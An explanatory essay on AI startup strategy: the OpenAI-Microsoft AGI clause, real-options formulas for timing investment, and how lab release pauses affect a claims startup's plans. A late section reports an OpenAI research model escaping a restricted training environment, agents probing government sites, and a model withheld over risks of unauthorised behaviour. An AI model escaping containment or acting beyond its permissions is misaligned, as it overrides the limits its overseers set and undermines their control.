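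OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which left the definition open to interpretation. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This test was easier to measure but had little to do with what a model could do, since a highly capable model sold at a loss would fail it.

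On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. A great deal of money still depended on the definition of AGI, on which experts disagree.

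The companies removed that dependence six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a total cap, through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and The Decoder reports that the clause is gone.

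| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Only technology from before AGI | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Only for technology from before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

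OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. The new contract therefore partly formalized what OpenAI was already doing. Microsoft remains its main cloud partner and a major shareholder, and can profit from OpenAI's progress without anyone having to decide what counts as AGI.

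The change was made about four months before Greg Brockman suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI. Under the original terms, Microsoft could have lost its rights to the model if OpenAI's board had formally declared it AGI. The October 2025 terms would have required the panel to decide whether the declaration was correct, and OpenAI's payments would have depended on that decision.

An insurer and the claims startup could repeat the mistake on a small scale if they agreed to a higher price once the startup's agent "reaches human level". They would do better to agree on a fee for each claim the agent settles without correction by a reviewer, because both can count those claims every month.

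## When should a company build now, wait or keep its options open?

The claims startup still has to decide when to build the agent that would settle claims. If it starts today, it may spend months working around the faults of a weak model. If it waits for a better model, it uses up part of its 18 months of cash, and a rival may build the agent first. Economists studied this kind of choice long before language models existed and found that a company can be better off postponing a project even when the project is worth more than it costs.

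### The value of waiting

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers of a new technology consider when a better version will arrive and how much better it will be. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) turned this into a model of companies' decisions, tested its predictions and found support for Rosenberg's argument. Faster progress can therefore slow sales for a time. An insurer that has just read about a lab's powerful unreleased model has a reason to delay buying the claims startup's current product.

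*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) calculates how much it is worth to delay an investment. It begins with a plan for a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can build the canal later, but it can't restore the park after building it, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

In their model, a company can pay a fixed cost *F* at any time for a project whose value *V* rises and falls unpredictably. While it waits, it can still invest if the news is good and walk away if the news is bad, but it gives up the income the project would have earned in the meantime. If *V* has no upward or downward trend, the company should invest only when *V* ÷ *F* reaches

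*b* ÷ (*b* − 1), where *b* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r* ÷ *σ*²)

Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ*² is the variance of the yearly percentage change in *V*. If both are 2%, *b* is 2, and the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. A variance of 2% means that *V* typically moves by about 14% a year, less than the stock market does. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), allows for investors who dislike risk and still finds that waiting until a project is worth twice its cost can be right.

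Waiting has value only if the company can't get its money back after spending it. A startup gains nothing by delaying a model subscription it can cancel at any time, but it may gain a lot by waiting before it signs a three-year lease or hires 20 people.

The startup could also lose its opportunity while it waits. McDonald and Siegel include the chance that a rival's better or cheaper product suddenly reduces *V* to zero, which is added to the interest rate in the formula. A 10% annual chance lowers the threshold in the example from 2 to 1.33, and a 20% chance lowers it to 1.24. But this comparison holds *V* fixed, and the same rival would also hurt a product already on sale. A crowded market is therefore a reason to decide quickly, and the right decision may be not to build at all.

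Few companies pay for a whole project at once. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) studies projects whose spending is spread over the construction period. It finds that investing whenever the expected value exceeds the cost can lead to far too much investment, even with moderate uncertainty. An early payment mostly buys the right to make later ones, which the company may not want to make.

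### How long to wait for better tools

In December 1999, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, applied similar reasoning to computers. It assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone with a calculation that would take 40 months on a current computer could then wait two years, buy a new one and finish at about the same time as someone who had started immediately. The best plan is to wait about 11 months, which gets the calculation done almost three months sooner than starting immediately.

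The same calculation works for a software project. Suppose the project needs *W* months with today's AI tools, the tools get faster at a continuous rate *g*, and the team can't change tools once it starts. If the team waits *s* months, it finishes after

*s* + *We*^(−*gs*) months

Suppose a project would take *W* months if started now, and AI progress shortens that time at a continuous rate of *g* per month. After a delay of *s* months, waiting another month shortens the work by about *gWe*^(−*gs*) months. Waiting brings the finish date forward as long as that reduction is more than a month, so the best delay is ln(*gW*) ÷ *g* months. The work then takes 1 ÷ *g* months, however large the project was originally. If *W* is already less than 1 ÷ *g*, the team finishes soonest by starting immediately.

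If tools double in speed every six months, their monthly growth rate, *g*, is 0.1155. Suppose a project would take 24 months with today's tools (*W* = 24). A team that can't change tools after it starts would finish soonest by waiting 8.8 months. The work would then take 1 ÷ *g*, or 8.7 months, so the team would finish 17.5 months from now. But a team that starts now and adopts better tools as they arrive would finish in ln(1 + *gW*) ÷ *g*, or 11.5 months.

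| Work with today's tools | Best delay if tools are fixed | Finish after that delay | Finish if the team starts now and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6.0 months | 4.6 months |
| 12 months | 2.8 months | 11.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 24 months | 8.8 months | 17.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 48 months | 14.8 months | 23.5 months | 16.3 months |

In this model, the upgrading team always finishes first, because it has the same tools as the waiting team and a head start. Waiting gets a project done sooner only if switching tools midway is impossible or very difficult. Fine-tuning a model, as PayPal did, makes switching almost that hard, but most of the claims startup's software is easier to move to new tools.

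In practice, teams upgrade their tools at intervals, and each upgrade takes time. If the team changes tools every three months, the 24-month project takes 12.6 months. Even if each of the four upgrades delays the work by two weeks, the team finishes in less than 15 months, still well ahead of the team that waited.

The six-month doubling is an assumption, and probably a generous one. METR's time horizons have doubled faster than that, but a doubled horizon doesn't mean a project gets done twice as fast. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the claims startup starts immediately, it finishes after 24 months. If it waits 8.8 months and tools double its working speed only once a year, it finishes after 23.2 months, less than a month sooner. If tools stop improving altogether,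 it finishes after almost 33 months.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives the earliest finish but leaves out the cost of the work. The upgrading team works for 11.5 months and the waiting team for 8.7. If the team costs $100,000 a month, starting now costs about $280,000 more and delivers the product six months earlier. The extra spending is worthwhile if the product will earn more than about $47,000 a month, or if a rival that starts today would sign up the best customers in those six months.

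Some work doesn't get faster with better AI. Suppose the startup spends half of the 24 months getting insurers' approval and agreeing with them on what counts as a correct decision. If it waits and then does everything with the tools available when it starts, even the best-timed delay saves only about two weeks. But if it does the slow work first and writes the software in the second year, when the tools are four times as fast, it finishes after 15 months. The startup should begin now with the work that AI can't speed up.

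Early work also gives the team knowledge and skills, though some of these go out of date. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic theory, describes models in which each technology requires its own skills, so people who have mastered the old one gain less from switching. What the startup learns about insurers' rules will still be useful after new AI models make its file splitter obsolete.

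A startup that releases a limited product now learns things from customers that it could not learn by waiting. If ten insurers use the product, for example, the startup will find out which claims they would trust to an agent instead of having to guess.

### Three plans for the claims startup

Suppose the startup has $5 million left and wants to sell an agent that settles routine claims without a reviewer. No model on sale is reliable enough yet. A reliable enough one might go on sale in about six months, in about a year, or after the startup's cash runs out in June 2028.

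The startup could commit fully, spending everything on finishing the agent so that it is ready the day a good enough model arrives. It could delay, selling its existing product and starting on the agent only once it can rent such a model. Or it could invest in stages, spending $1 million now to connect to insurers' records and get the insurers' approval, then spending the rest only when a model passes its tests. The payoffs below are invented and are given in millions of dollars after costs.

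| Plan | Early (40% chance) | Middle (40%) | Late (20%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 12 | 6 | −5 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Delay | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Staged investment | 7 | 5 | −1 | 4.6 | 5 |

Full commitment has by far the highest expected value, which weights each payoff by its probability. Regret is how much less a plan earns than the best plan for the date the model arrives. If the model is late, full commitment earns $6 million less than delay. Staged investment is never more than $5 million behind the best plan, so a founder who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose it.

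The plan with the highest expected value depends heavily on the chance of a late arrival. If the remaining probability is split equally between early and middle arrival, full commitment is best when the chance of a late arrival is below 43%, staged investment when it is between 43% and 60%, and delay when it is above 60%. Two people who disagree about timelines could therefore choose opposite plans even if both calculate correctly.

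Comparing options by their largest regret doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when forecasters disagree by years. But the result is very sensitive to the most extreme payoff in the table, so an optimist can change it just by exaggerating that payoff. If full commitment earned $16 million in the early case instead of $12 million, the largest regret from staged investment would rise to $9 million, and full commitment would be the better choice on both measures.

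An investor with stakes in 20 startups can judge a startup's strategy by its expected value and accept a one-in-five chance that the company loses everything, provided the others don't all fail for the same reason. The founder has only one company, so may be less willing to take that risk. If both sit on the board, they may argue about the forecast for AI progress when they disagree about how much risk to take.

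### Warning signs and decision dates

A startup that knew in advance when the model would arrive would commit fully in the early and middle cases and delay in the late one. Its expected value would be $7.4 million, which is $1.2 million more than if it committed fully in every case. All of that gain comes from delaying in the late case. The startup should therefore look mainly for signs that the model will be late, since signs of an earlier arrival wouldn't change its plan to commit fully.

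A test of the next model can provide such a sign. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of failing if the capability will arrive early, 50% if in the middle and 90% if late. A failure raises the chance of a late arrival from 20% to 43%. After a failure, full commitment is worth $1.9 million, less than staged investment ($2.6 million) or delay ($2.5 million). Running the test before choosing a plan adds about $320,000 to the expected value, if the short wait does no harm. The startup's 200 tests cost far less than that.

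The startup can set its decision dates by working backwards from when its cash runs out. If that is June 2028 and raising more takes six months, it needs paying customers by December 2027. If an insurer takes nine months to approve a supplier, the startup has to apply in March 2027, probably before anyone knows whether the agent will work. It can apply with the jobs that today's models already do well, so that approval doesn't depend on the forecast.

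| Date | What to check | Reason to spend more | Reason to cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Insurers that have started the approval process | Two or more | None |
| June 2027 | Model fees for drafting one decision | About 55 cents | About 89 cents or more |
| September 2027 | Drafts that reviewers accept unchanged | More than 80% | Less than half |
| December 2027 | Insurers paying for the product | Two or more | None |

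The June figures are what a $2 run should cost by then if costs fall 13-fold or fivefold a year. At the fivefold rate, the feature becomes affordable too late to help. The startup can therefore find out in June if its cost forecast is wrong, a year before the error would show in its bank balance.

The other thresholds are only examples, but the startup should write down its own before it starts, because people who have spent six months on a feature can usually find a reason to spend three more. An executive's new prediction of when AGI will arrive is a poor warning sign because the startup can't learn from it whether a model it can rent will settle a claim correctly.

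### When a capability exists but customers can't buy it

A lab may have a good enough model but not sell it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed on October 1 with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second pause in three months.

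An 11-day pause in training may not delay a product much. But on September 28, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A startup would want that persistence in an agent that works through long claim files. The wait for a better Astra was short this time, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

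A released model can still be unavailable to new customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, so an application company that expects such shortages has a reason to become a customer before it needs much capacity.

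Labs may also decide to keep their best models for themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. People inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. The sources are anonymous, but the companies' replies also suggest that customers could wait longer for new models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

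One option under discussion is for labs to offer outsiders products for fields such as enterprise work, science and mathematics. This could be worse for application companies than a delay in access to new models. For example, a lab could sell a finished product for handling insurance claims, built on a model that a startup in that business can't rent, although the market may be too small to interest the lab.

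*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's proposal for a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The lab could still sell the model during that time, so the rule would not require customers to wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, during which its staff can use the new model for safety and security work.

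The wait would affect customers indirectly, by delaying later models. If a lab takes 12 weeks to produce each improved model and the law adds the full 60 to 90 days each time, the lab would release three or four improved models in 18 months instead of about six. The real effect would probably be smaller, because older models could still help with research and the rule would apply only to large advances.

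Other steps in the same essay matter more to a company that needs a model next year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes mandatory testing and auditing, and by Parekh's account the testers could block a release. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

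Labs will probably add more internal checks too. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a lab finds a problem at that stage, it may never announce the model that customers would have waited for.

Slower progress in AI tools hurts a company that waits more than one that has already started. If tools double in speed every nine months instead of six, a team that starts the 24-month project now and upgrades as tools improve finishes after 13.6 months, about two months later than at the six-month pace. A team that waits 8.8 months and then sticks with the tools available at that point finishes after 21 months, three months after the claims startup runs out of cash.

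The startup can reduce the risk by testing models from several labs and keeping an open-weight model in its tests, since nobody can withdraw a model the startup has already downloaded. But that doesn't help if the only model that can settle claims is still unreleased.

The startup should therefore forecast when it can rent the capability, and that changes the choice between the three plans. Suppose a lab has a one-in-three chance of withholding any model that would otherwise have reached the startup in the early or middle period. The chance of a late arrival rises from 20% to 47%, and staged investment then has a higher expected value than full commitment ($2.7 million against $2.5 million). If the model never goes on sale, staged investment loses the startup $1 million instead of $5 million, and the startup keeps its links to insurers' records.
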